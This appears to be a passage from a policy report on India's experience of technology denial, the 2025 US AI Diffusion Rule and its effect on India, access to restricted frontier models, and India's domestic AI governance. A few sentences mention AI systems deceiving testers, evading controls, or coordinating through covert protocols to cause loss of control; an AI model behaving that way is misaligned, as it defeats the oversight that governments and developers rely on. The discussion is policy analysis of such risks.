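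ISRO began developing its own cryogenic stage in 1994. That year, Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, the head of the project, on espionage charges that federal investigators later found false. The Russian stages first flew in 2001, about five years after the original target for the rocket. Only two of the six launches that used them succeeded, although Indian boosters caused two of the four failures. ISRO's own stage failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014.

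By ISRO's estimates, a programme starting from the 1991 contract should have produced an Indian stage by about 1997 with Soviet technology and by 2006 without it. Losing the technology therefore explains perhaps nine of the 17 years of delay. ISRO had also underestimated the difficulty of the work, and American restrictions on its other purchases may have contributed to the remaining delay.

India may also have had more help than it has officially admitted. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, a minister told parliament that the revised Russian deal included no technology, but ISRO scientists claimed to have received drawings of the engine from Russian experts. After the 2010 failure, ISRO's chairman did not rule out asking Russia for more help (Clark 2010, *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine*). Still, the cryogenic engine is the strongest of the self-reliance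 stories, because India now makes its own, and one helped to launch its successful Moon lander in 2023.

The ban did little to stop Indian missiles. American officials worried mainly that ISRO would learn skills useful for long-range missiles, such as how to integrate rocket stages. But The Space Review notes that cryogenic engines are considered unusable in such missiles because their fuel has to stay extremely cold. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and India tested one with a range of over 5,000 kilometres in April 2012, almost two years before its cryogenic stage worked.

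### Sanctions after the 1998 tests

American law required broad economic sanctions after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. The United States stopped most aid, government-backed export credit and military sales, and joined other rich countries in opposing new World Bank loans to India except for humanitarian needs. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans.

*The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) describes the sanctions' effect as "modest but measurable". Net capital inflows to India in April to June 1998 were about $4.2 billion (roughly 1% of GDP) lower than a year earlier, though the Asian financial crisis probably explains some of the fall. India raised a similar sum by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and the United States lifted almost all the economic sanctions within six months.

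Restrictions on technology lasted longer. In November 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce put 40 Indian organisations and many of their subordinate bodies on its Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods, and said it would refuse most applications. In March 2000 the department removed 51 Indian names but kept C-DAC on the list. The list had reached well beyond weapons makers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) shows that the names removed included the Institute of Mathematical Sciences, a food research laboratory and two factories that made military clothing.

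Indian engineers were developing flight-control software for the country's light combat aircraft with the American company Lockheed Martin, but the US government ended the cooperation after India's nuclear tests. The engineers finished the software in India, and the aircraft first flew in January 2001. However, its engine was American, and the production version still uses an American one.

President Bush waived the remaining 1998 sanctions on 22 September 2001, shortly after the 11 September attacks. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001) then removed many more Indian organisations from the list. ISRO's headquarters came off in 2004, and several more space and defence bodies followed in 2011. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed India's main nuclear research centre, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, as well as a second atomic research centre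 and the state company Indian Rare Earths. A US official quoted by ThePrint said this would help the two countries secure supplies of critical minerals and clean energy.

India made few of the concessions Washington had demanded in 1998, apart from halting its tests and tightening its export controls. The Americans eased their own controls mostly because they wanted India as a partner.

### Which programmes suffered

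Technology denial most clearly harmed civilian programmes. Tarapur lost generating capacity, forecasters waited a long time for a weaker computer, and ISRO's satellite rocket was years late. India's bomb programme used none of these, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite more than two decades of restrictions.

The controls may still have slowed the weapons programme in ways that are hard to see. The smuggled heavy water and the shortage of uranium suggest important materials were hard to get. With free access to foreign equipment, India might have built a larger arsenal sooner. A defender of the controls could also say they were meant to deter other countries, which a history of Indian programmes cannot test.

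The self-reliance account has a selection problem too. Indians remember the PARAM supercomputer and the cryogenic engine because they eventually worked, and counting only the successes would suggest that denial always produces a substitute. India has been trying since the 1980s to build a jet engine for its combat aircraft, but no fighter in service uses it.

### What carries over to AI chips

C-DAC got around the Cray restrictions by linking chips it could buy freely. The same approach would not work against controls on advanced AI chips, because the chips themselves are restricted. Indian engineers might get more out of older or weaker chips, as C-DAC did, but they would still have to import them.

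Making such chips in India would be much harder than making a PARAM or a rocket engine. ISRO needed only a few working engines, whereas a chip factory has to produce millions of nearly flawless parts at a competitive price. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. India's government chip laboratory at Mohali makes 180-nanometre chips, which were advanced around 2000, while Nvidia's H100 uses what the industry calls a 4-nanometre process. China has a far larger chip industry than India and was still trying to develop advanced printing machines in January 2025. On the day the United States removed the Indian nuclear centres from its Entity List, it added a Chinese developer of this technology.

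Delay would also matter more for AI chips than it did for rockets. The stage that flew in 2014 could still do the job ISRO had wanted it for in 1991, but the second Cray was unsaleable about three years after the company built it. An AI chip that arrived 20 years late would be useless for frontier work.

The earlier cases are a better guide to how governments and suppliers behave. Russia sold India finished rocket engines after withdrawing the technology to make them, and a government that controls AI chips may likewise sell them but withhold the technology to make them. Washington may also loosen its controls when it wants something from India. If the controls stay in place, India will probably look for another seller, as it did when it needed fuel for the Tarapur reactors. That may be harder with chips, because TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, whereas France, China and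 Russia could all supply enriched uranium.

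## How US chip rules ranked India, and how India responded

In January 2025, the United States published a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips India could buy, in the same week that it took India's main nuclear research centre off its Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers and put India in the middle one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before exporters had to comply, so it may never have reduced the number of chips India bought. But the ranking was an official statement of how far the US government trusted India with AI, and many Indians thought their country deserved more trust.

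### Eighteen favoured places

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, but made exceptions. Companies based in eighteen places could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The eighteen were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau kept its existing strict controls on Macau and on countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

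The middle tier covered every country outside the top and bottom tiers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. India was in it by default, along with Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Pakistan. The rule gave India and Pakistan the same allowance, although Indian diplomats had spent years persuading Washington to stop treating the two countries as a pair.

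The Bureau had two tests for the top tier. A government had to have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and the country's companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and its allies. The Bureau did not say which test India had failed. The second is partly a test of political alignment, and India was unlikely to do well on it because it buys Russian missiles and values its strategic autonomy.

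### How many chips India could have bought

The rule measured chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is a little over 15,800. The Bureau allowed each middle-tier country 790 million TPP under ordinary licences, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

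Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) calculates that Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.2 times the TPP of an H100, so the cap would have covered only around 22,000 B200s. The cap applied to 2025, 2026 and 2027 together, though India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* describes it as an annual limit, which would have tripled India's allowance.

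The cap took no account of population. Luxembourg, also in the middle tier, could have bought one H100 for about every 13 residents, compared with one for every 29,000 in India. But the cap covered only chips bought under ordinary licences, which were one of several ways to buy them.

| Route | Who could use it in India | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | Any eligible buyer | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
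| Ordinary licences | Other buyers | 790 million TPP for the whole country up to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after security assurances from the Indian government | The same buyers | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for the whole country | 100,000 |
| National approval | Each approved data centre operator, Indian or foreign | 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |
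| Universal approval | Approved companies from the United States or the eighteen favoured places | 7% of the company's total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the company |

Contrary to the claim that Washington limited India to 50,000 chips, several approved operators could have worked there at once, each with its own allowance. The Takshashila Institution notes that by 2027 one approved Indian company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s and was the world's largest publicly known AI cluster at the time.

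To get approval, an operator had to go through what the Bureau called an "intensive application process", in which several US departments would examine its security and its business with Chinese and other embargoed military organisations. The Secretariat's *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules* predicted that companies from the middle tier would find this more difficult than others would. The rule did not last long enough for an Indian company to find out how difficult the process was.

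The Bureau also limited approved operators to clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind what it thought the most advanced models would require. Companies in the eighteen favoured places had no such limit at home. An Indian company could have bought a great many chips and still, by design, been a year behind. This limit supports the Indian complaint about rank better than the figure of 50,000 does.

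### Limits on models

The rule also controlled a model's weights, the numbers set during training, if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is the lower of the two thresholds that the Strategic Foresight Group later proposed for extra safety measures. Indian companies could not expect a licence to hold the weights of such American models. An American company could store them at its own data centre in India if it met security conditions, and Indians could still use the models over the internet.

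The rule would also have applied to Indian developers of large closed models. The Bureau claimed authority over such models trained abroad if the chips were made with American technology, as nearly all advanced AI chips were. A company in Bengaluru that had trained a frontier model would have needed American permission to send the weights to most other countries, unless a freely downloadable model was already as good. Open-weight models were exempt, so the company could have avoided this requirement by publishing the weights.

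Renting chips abroad would not have helped much with training at this scale, because buyers in the favoured places had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the top tier enough computing power to train such a model.

### The cap against India's own plans

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's main programme for public access to compute. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, a little under half of it for compute. Its first goal was 10,000 chips. Two weeks after the American rule came out, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced that private companies had offered 18,693, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 of the closely related H200. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 38,000 and included chips from AMD, Intel and Google. In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised another 20,000. Researchers and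 start-ups pay about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour per chip after a government subsidy.

The H100s and H200s in the first batch would have used about 29% of the national cap if all of them had counted. If all 38,000 chips had been as powerful as an H100, they would have used about three-quarters of the cap, and the 20,000 promised in 2026 would have pushed India over it.

Many of these chips would not have counted towards the cap, though. They belong to private cloud companies, and the government subsidises their use. Each company could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Chips already in the country on 13 January 2025 were also outside the cap. The larger suppliers would have had more trouble. Yotta, a Mumbai company that supplied about half of the first batch, had planned to have 32,768 Nvidia chips by the end of 2025. Without approval as an operator, it could have used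 up most of the country's allowance by itself.

Money limited the public programme more than the cap did. At around $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would have cost $1.5 billion, more than the mission's entire budget, even without buildings and electricity. The government also divided its chips among many users. Its largest early grant gave Sarvam, an Indian AI company, 4,096 H100s for six months. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, around a quarter of the threshold for American controls on models. The American rule would have allowed the government to give Sarvam four times as many chips.

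The cap mattered far more to private plans. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* named two projects that might suffer: a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance and Nvidia planned at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and a plan by Nvidia and the Tata Group to build large-scale AI infrastructure. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 of them. That is fourteen times the national cap and more than double what one approved operator could have installed by 2027. Reliance could still have rented space to American cloud companies with universal approval, but it could not have filled Jamnagar with its own chips by then.

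American companies would have found it easier than Indian ones to deploy chips in India. A company with two million H100s worldwide could have put 140,000 there under the 7% limit. After the rule was withdrawn, Google announced a $15 billion AI centre at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and Microsoft promised to spend $17.5 billion in India. The universal route might have allowed much of this investment. India would then have had plenty of computing power, but American companies would have owned it.

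### The American case and the Indian replies

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the rule mainly on security grounds. It argued that advanced models could help people without special training make chemical or biological weapons, and assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not get at home. A worldwide licence requirement would let American officials see where the chips were going.

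This worry had some basis in India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year. India had not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so its government had no particular reason to stop the trade. One company's exports are weak evidence about a whole country, but they show why American officials might want to know who was buying.

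The Bureau also gave a less altruistic reason, that American security "requires that the United States maintain technological leadership" in AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly called the stakes "just profound" if China, and not the United States, determined the future of AI (Republic World (2025)). Indians who suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping ahead can cite these statements. A defender of the rules could plausibly answer that both reasons were sincere, and that India had more to fear from Chinese leadership in AI than from American leadership, but this explains the controls on China better than a limit on India.

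Outlook Business reported that India's IT ministry began discussions with other parts of the government. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, which represents chip and electronics companies, said the restriction would challenge the country's hardware plans (Telecom Live, *Proposed US restriction on AI chip export threatens India’s AI hardware plans*). Its president, Ashok Chandak, spoke of "18 so-called friendly countries" with full access and warned of economic and geopolitical consequences. He said the industry had already made its case to the ministry once during the 120-day comment period (India Seatrade News).

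Strategic writers were more divided. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* accepts that Indian companies still had ways to get all the chips they needed. It welcomes the repeal anyway, on grounds of strategic autonomy, and argues that the rule would have affected where capital and skilled people went. This argument is sensible, because an investor choosing between Mumbai and Tokyo in 2025 would have noticed that only Mumbai needed special permission from Washington, even if that permission was likely to come.

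*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule gave middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open-source AI, where China was the most prolific contributor. India offered a small example at the end of January 2025, before the rule was due to take effect, when Vaishnaw said that India would host the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on its own servers. He was responding to the models' low cost and high quality and to worries about privacy, not to the rule. But his announcement shows how readily a government wary of China would use a Chinese model that nobody could switch off.

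Nuclear history was less prominent in these reactions than one might expect. The industry bodies complained about hardware, investment and rank. It was the Americans who used nuclear vocabulary, with the Bureau wanting to prevent the "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". Here "proliferation" meant the spread of a technology to new places, the narrow sense that Trivedi had objected to in 1967. The rule did not limit how many chips American companies could install in the United States.

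### After the withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Indians had made much the same objection. India benefited from the change, but its objections were probably not decisive, because others had lobbied harder. Nvidia had called the rule a "sweeping overreach", and Oracle had warned that it would hand most of the market to Chinese competitors. On the day of the announcement, President Trump was in Saudi Arabia, at the start of a tour in which he promised large chip sales to the Gulf.

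Indian cloud companies were relieved, according to India Business & Trade, and industry leaders used the occasion to call for self-reliance in AI. The US government had also warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The warning made little difference in India, where hardly anyone was using the chips, but it meant the US government was still trying to control what Indians could buy from China.

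The announcement did not repeal the rule. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the department told its officials not to enforce it but left the text in the regulations. The text was still there as of July 2026. In practice, the United States went back to the rules in force before January 2025, under which most countries outside the groups of concern, including India, could generally receive advanced chips without a licence. India's access therefore depended on an instruction that the department could have changed without writing a new rule, until the regulation of November 2026 removed most of the text.

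The United Arab Emirates had to negotiate for export status close to what India already had. In July 2026 Washington moved it into a more trusted group of countries for export purposes, one that India had joined in 2018. Most buyers in the Emirates still need a licence for advanced chips. According to Covington, the exceptions include the government, several large American companies, and two local companies, G42 and Core42. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies, a condition Indian companies have not faced.

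The US has also changed its treatment of China, which makes the January 2025 rule harder to defend. A year after the rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips such as the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, and began to consider them case by case. The US government had proposed to ration these chips in India partly to keep them out of China, but was now willing to consider allowing direct sales to China. It may have had good commercial reasons for the change, but it had given India different reasons for the limits.

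India's standing in the wider export control system is still ambiguous. Just Security, an American site on law and security policy, wrote in 2026 that closer allies get faster licences and more access, while India's partnership is "something in between". Its examples include defence technology such as submarine tracking, where the United States wants India's cooperation but shares less with India than with allies.

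### Agreements with Washington

India already had a technology partnership with the United States when the Diffusion Rule came out, but the rule did not put India in the top tier. The partnership, called the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology, was launched in January 2023 and included AI and semiconductors. In February 2025, a month after the rule, Modi and Trump replaced the initiative with a programme called TRUST and promised a joint plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. Relations then worsened over trade and Russian oil, and by August most Indian exports to the United States faced tariffs of 50%.

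India was initially left out of Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The declaration aims to reduce dependence on China without naming it. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain joined at the launch in December 2025. India's opposition Congress party blamed the country's absence on worsening relations between Modi and Trump. In January, the new American ambassador announced that India would be invited, and India signed on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in Delhi. Two weeks earlier, India and the United States had agreed on the trade framework in which they promised to increase trade in advanced chips.

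India had an enormous market to offer, along with engineers who design chips for many of the world's large semiconductor companies and its first commercial chip factories, which were under construction. India's gains are less clear, because the declaration is not a treaty and does not promise any member a quantity of chips. Membership may make it awkward for Washington to put India back in a second tier, and Indian officials may hear about new controls earlier. Others had written the declaration before India signed it, much as others had written the nuclear suppliers' rules, but this time India became a member.

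Four months later, in its first test, Pax Silica failed to guarantee its members access. The June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, including those from member countries. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the order to the American attempt in the 1990s to control PGP, an encryption program, as if it were ammunition. That attempt failed because people could copy the program and publish it abroad. A government can control a model like Mythos much more easily as long as its weights stay on the company's servers, and India had no copy of them.

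### Restricted models and security findings

India eventually got access to Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists the companies that launched the project with Anthropic, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. None of them is Indian. On 3 July Krishnan of the IT ministry said India was talking to the Americans about joining so that it could "stress-test" its critical systems, and had already begun testing with other models.

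Krishnan also said on 3 July that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. On 13 July, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* reported a very different claim, that those models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Neither figure is a good measure of how exposed India was while it waited, because a weaker model might check most of a system's code and still miss the few flaws that matter most.

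CERT-In, the cybersecurity agency, had access to the model by early November, about seven months after Glasswing began. IT ministry sources said the agency would send tests to the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to a Press Trust of India report carried by the Free Press Journal. That caution is understandable, because finding flaws in the software of a power grid or payment system requires CERT-In to show that software to a model run by a foreign company, and the results would be valuable to anyone who intercepted them. The sources spoke only of CERT-In, whose access does not help an Indian bank or software company that wants to run its own tests.

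India would not have learned from Mythos about the encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, because the companies found them with unreleased models. Hindustan Times reported the news in India within hours in *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* (2026). The companies had told the US government beforehand, and American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No one has publicly confirmed that India was briefed.

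CERT-In published advice on a related subject on 4 December, a day before the announcement. According to Makhana Mornings' *CERT-In* (2026), it urged organisations to prepare for quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. It advised them to identify the systems they depend on, then start with those that are open to the public or hold data that must stay private for years. Despite the timing, CERT-In did not need a private warning to write this advice, because two days earlier the US National Security Agency had publicly told the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same preparations. CERT-In also set no common deadline, which would have been a relaxed response if it had known of flaws in encryption already in use, although the British officials who did know saw no immediate threat either.

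## What India's domestic AI rules show about its position abroad

CERT-In's advice on quantum computers was voluntary, like most of what the Indian government has asked of companies that build or use AI. This reluctance to bind companies at home is some reason to expect India to oppose strict rules abroad, because it would have to turn any treaty limit into domestic law, and a minister who thinks licences would hurt Indian start-ups will not like them better in a treaty. But it is only partly true that India regulates AI lightly, and governments often do not take their domestic preferences into international negotiations.

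### A permission rule that lasted two weeks

In April 2023, India's IT ministry told parliament that it was not considering an AI law. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, it tried to make online platforms get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), platforms also had to label such systems as fallible, warn users through a pop-up, and attach metadata to AI-generated content so that officials could trace it.

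The advisory had a political trigger. In February, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist, and it replied that critics had accused him of policies some experts called fascist. A general election was weeks away. The advisory told platforms not to let AI threaten the electoral process, but it did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The ministry had not defined "unreliable", chosen a test or set up an office to handle applications. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said the advisory was aimed only at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text.

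*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as a sign of agility, which is generous. Withdrawing a bad rule quickly is better than defending it, but a well-prepared ministry would have worked out who would test the models before requiring permission for them. The rule's legal force was also doubtful, since advisories are not binding under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out. Still, the officials' first reaction to an AI system that alarmed them was to require a licence, which is unexpected from a government opposed to restrictions on principle.

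### The 2025 guidelines

The ministry's next attempt was much gentler. In January 2025 it published a draft report on AI governance, which BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines* describes as promoting self-regulation. The draft received more than 2,500 responses. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, the professor who now sits on the UN's scientific panel, then wrote the final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the ministry released on 5 November. Ravindran and two other members had also worked on the draft, so a change of direction was unlikely. The law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) presents the guidelines as a way to put the draft's recommendations into practice.

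The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance written for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are:

- trust;
- people first;
- innovation over restraint;
- fairness and equity;
- accountability;
- systems that are "understandable by design";
- safety, resilience and sustainability.

The third principle, "innovation over restraint", bears most on international limits. The committee says it gives responsible innovation priority over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. At the launch, Principal Scientific Adviser Ajay Kumar Sood instead highlighted "Do No Harm" as the framework's core principle, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), although it is not one of the seven. The two are compatible because other things are not equal when one choice is more dangerous, but on that reading the third principle settles very few real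 disputes.

The committee wanted existing regulators to govern how people use AI in each sector, and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". It saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage" because current laws cover many harms. Impersonating someone with a deepfake, for example, can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee asked for a review where it was unsure, as with India's ban on clinics telling parents the sex of a foetus, since an AI model that reads scans could be misused to reveal it.

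The largest gap the committee found is in the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but it probably doesn't protect chatbots, which generate their own answers. The committee recommended amending the act to settle who is responsible. It also advised regulators to avoid "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions, etc." unless they were necessary, which looks like a lesson from March 2024. In December Jitin Prasada, who is also a junior IT minister, confirmed to the upper house that the guidelines do not legally require independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

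The committee proposed coordinating all this through an AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and advised by a smaller panel of experts. The group would include the IT ministry, the home ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs and regulators such as the central bank, so the officials who write AI rules would work with the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty. The proposed members do not include the defence ministry, which would surely want a say in any limit on frontier AI.

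The committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents, with reports from regulators, companies and the public. Companies would report in confidence and without the threat of penalties, so that officials could learn which harms actually occur in India. This is a sensible way to start collecting evidence, but it depends on companies choosing to report their own failures.

India is much stricter about cybersecurity. Since 2022, CERT-In has required companies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours, including attacks on AI systems. The Strategic Foresight Group proposed an international deadline of about 72 hours for reporting the theft of an AI model, so India already gives its own companies less time to report such a theft. But the Indian rule covers attacks on a system, and it is less clear that a company would have to report a model that evaded its controls without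 an outside attacker.

### What the guidelines recommend on loss of control

Although its document puts innovation over restraint, the committee lists loss of control as one of six categories of AI risk. The others are malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The committee warns that advanced systems might communicate with each other through "covert protocols" and cause "disruptive loss of control".

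The committee proposes modest remedies. It wants people to be able to review or override AI at critical decision points. It suggests automatic circuit breakers for systems that act too quickly for this, such as trading programs, and regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors. These would help if a system misbehaved while running a power grid. They would do much less about a model that deceived its testers, or that caused harm before deployment, as happened in the 2026 break-ins.

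In the introduction, the committee notes that some experts think AI will outperform people in scientific research and other work within a decade, and asks what this would mean for governance. It does not really answer the question. It recommends foresight research and simulation exercises, but no thresholds for capability or computing power, and no authority to stop a training run. An Indian negotiator could cite the guidelines in support of human oversight, but not to argue for or against a cap on training.

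### A safety institute with a small budget

Vaishnaw announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office relies on universities and other partners for much of the research. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes, which was founded in 2024 without India. No law lets the Indian institute force a company to hand over a model. In February 2026, a government briefing (Press Information Bureau, 2026) still listed the institute among those that the guidelines recommend establishing.

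The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, which received about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) over five years, or 0.2% of the mission's original budget. Sarvam's grant of 4,096 chips for six months would cost more than five times as much at the mission's subsidised price for computing time. Britain initially gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute. The Indian allocation predates the institute, and the government may have added to it since, but it fairly reflects how low a priority safety testing was in 2024.

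The money has mostly supported university projects on practical tools, such as ways to detect deepfakes, reduce bias or make a model forget particular data. These suit a country worried about harms it already sees. Unlike its British counterpart, the institute is not known for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Without that expertise, India could not check whether other countries were keeping to a treaty and would have to trust the Americans and Chinese to check each other.

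### Where the rules are strict

The government has been far more willing to regulate fake images and video. Its new rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after publication and on the last day of the Delhi summit. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* calls them India's first binding obligations specific to AI, and notes that they apply only to intermediaries, the services that carry other people's content.

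Platforms must label realistic AI-generated material, and large social networks must ask users to declare it and then check their answers. The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order, and two hours after a complaint to remove intimate images shared without consent. Platforms that fail to comply risk losing their legal protection for what users post.

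The three-hour deadline covers all unlawful content, including material made without AI. It will help some victims of deepfakes, but leaves platforms almost no time to question an order to remove political criticism. The rules are strict about speech but do not restrict what a model can do.

Finance arguably had binding AI rules first. In February 2025 the stock market regulator made the firms it supervises solely responsible for the AI tools they use, even if another company built them. It also requires exchanges to approve the automated trading strategies that brokers offer to ordinary investors. This is effectively licensing, and it works because the exchanges already know the brokers and can cut off their access. Banking is regulated more loosely. The central bank's report on AI only makes recommendations, including tolerating one-off errors by firms that took proper care.

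Two official committees have made different recommendations on copyright. Ravindran's committee favoured letting developers mine text and data while protecting copyright holders. A month later, a committee under the commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, and authors could not refuse, but the companies would pay royalties from their revenue to a central body. Nasscom, the technology industry's main association, dissented. The proposal is a serious intervention in the market, but it would guarantee companies paid access to training data, whereas an international limit would restrict how much training they could do.

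Indian officials also act without new rules. In July 2026 Krishnan said that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to switch off electric vehicles remotely. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that one of the apps had left rickshaws stranded. Most of these measures deal with harm that people can already see and leave most of the work to companies or existing regulators.

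### Do light rules mean opposition to limits?

The committee's refusal to regulate the underlying technology is the best domestic evidence that India would oppose international AI restrictions, because a limit on training would regulate the technology itself. If the government firmly opposes such regulation, its negotiators will prefer rules on harmful uses, ask for voluntary language and resist any threshold based on computing power.

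But other countries' behaviour gives little support to the idea that domestic AI rules generally predict a country's position abroad. Ravindran's committee describes Britain as applying broad principles through existing regulators, much as India does. Yet India signed the Paris statement, while Britain did not because it found the statement too weak on global governance. The United States fits the pattern better, since it rejects both heavy regulation at home and global governance. China regulates generative AI closely, but this does not show that it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

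India's nuclear history is a clearer counterexample. The Atomic Energy Act of 1962 gave the central government tight control over nuclear materials and power, and for decades private companies could not run a reactor. India still refused to join the NPT, so other governments could not judge its willingness to accept the treaty from its strict control at home.

A country with light domestic rules might even favour a strict international limit. If the threshold were high enough, the limit would place little immediate burden on India, and India would still benefit from the added safety.

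### Limited capacity

A weak regulator may choose voluntary rules because it cannot enforce anything else. Ravindran's committee acknowledges "constraints on regulatory capacity" and says that officials often lack the technical knowledge to buy AI systems or manage their risks. The 2024 advisory and the safety institute's budget also suggest limited capacity. The strict rules are consistent with this explanation too, because a takedown deadline requires little work from the government and makes the platforms do the checking.

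If capacity to enforce rules is India's main constraint, it should find a cap on the largest AI training runs easier to administer than a broad AI law at home. A law covering every risky use of AI would require thousands of decisions about hospitals, banks, employers and police forces, while a cap might require officials to watch only a handful of data centres. India would probably ask for technical help, time to train inspectors and a share in the test results.

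Limited capacity only partly explains India's low spending on AI safety. India has run nuclear plants and launched Moon missions, so it can build specialised institutions when its leaders want them. The government chose to give safety 0.2% of the AI mission's budget, and it could hire more people if it made safety a priority.

### Keeping the option to regulate

The guidelines best fit a third reading, that the government wants to wait without giving up its right to act. Ravindran's committee rejected a law only "at this stage", expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory, and put new laws for emerging risks in its long-term plan. Krishnan once said the government would make new AI rules only if "absolutely necessary", according to Outlook Money's *Govt Prefers Existing Laws Over New Regulations To Govern AI*. On 3 July 2026 he said "We may need to make a new law" and that the time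 for regulation was "getting right", and by October Vaishnaw was promising a new law.

India treats data in a similar way, refusing to promise free data flows even though its law allows them by default. But trade agreements can be a misleading comparison, because those on data usually forbid a government to impose certain restrictions, whereas an AI safety treaty would require it to impose some. India could sign such a treaty and still adopt stricter rules, losing only the freedom to be more permissive. A government that wanted to protect both freedoms would seek an expiry date, regular reviews or a right to withdraw, and would insist on choosing its own methods of enforcement.

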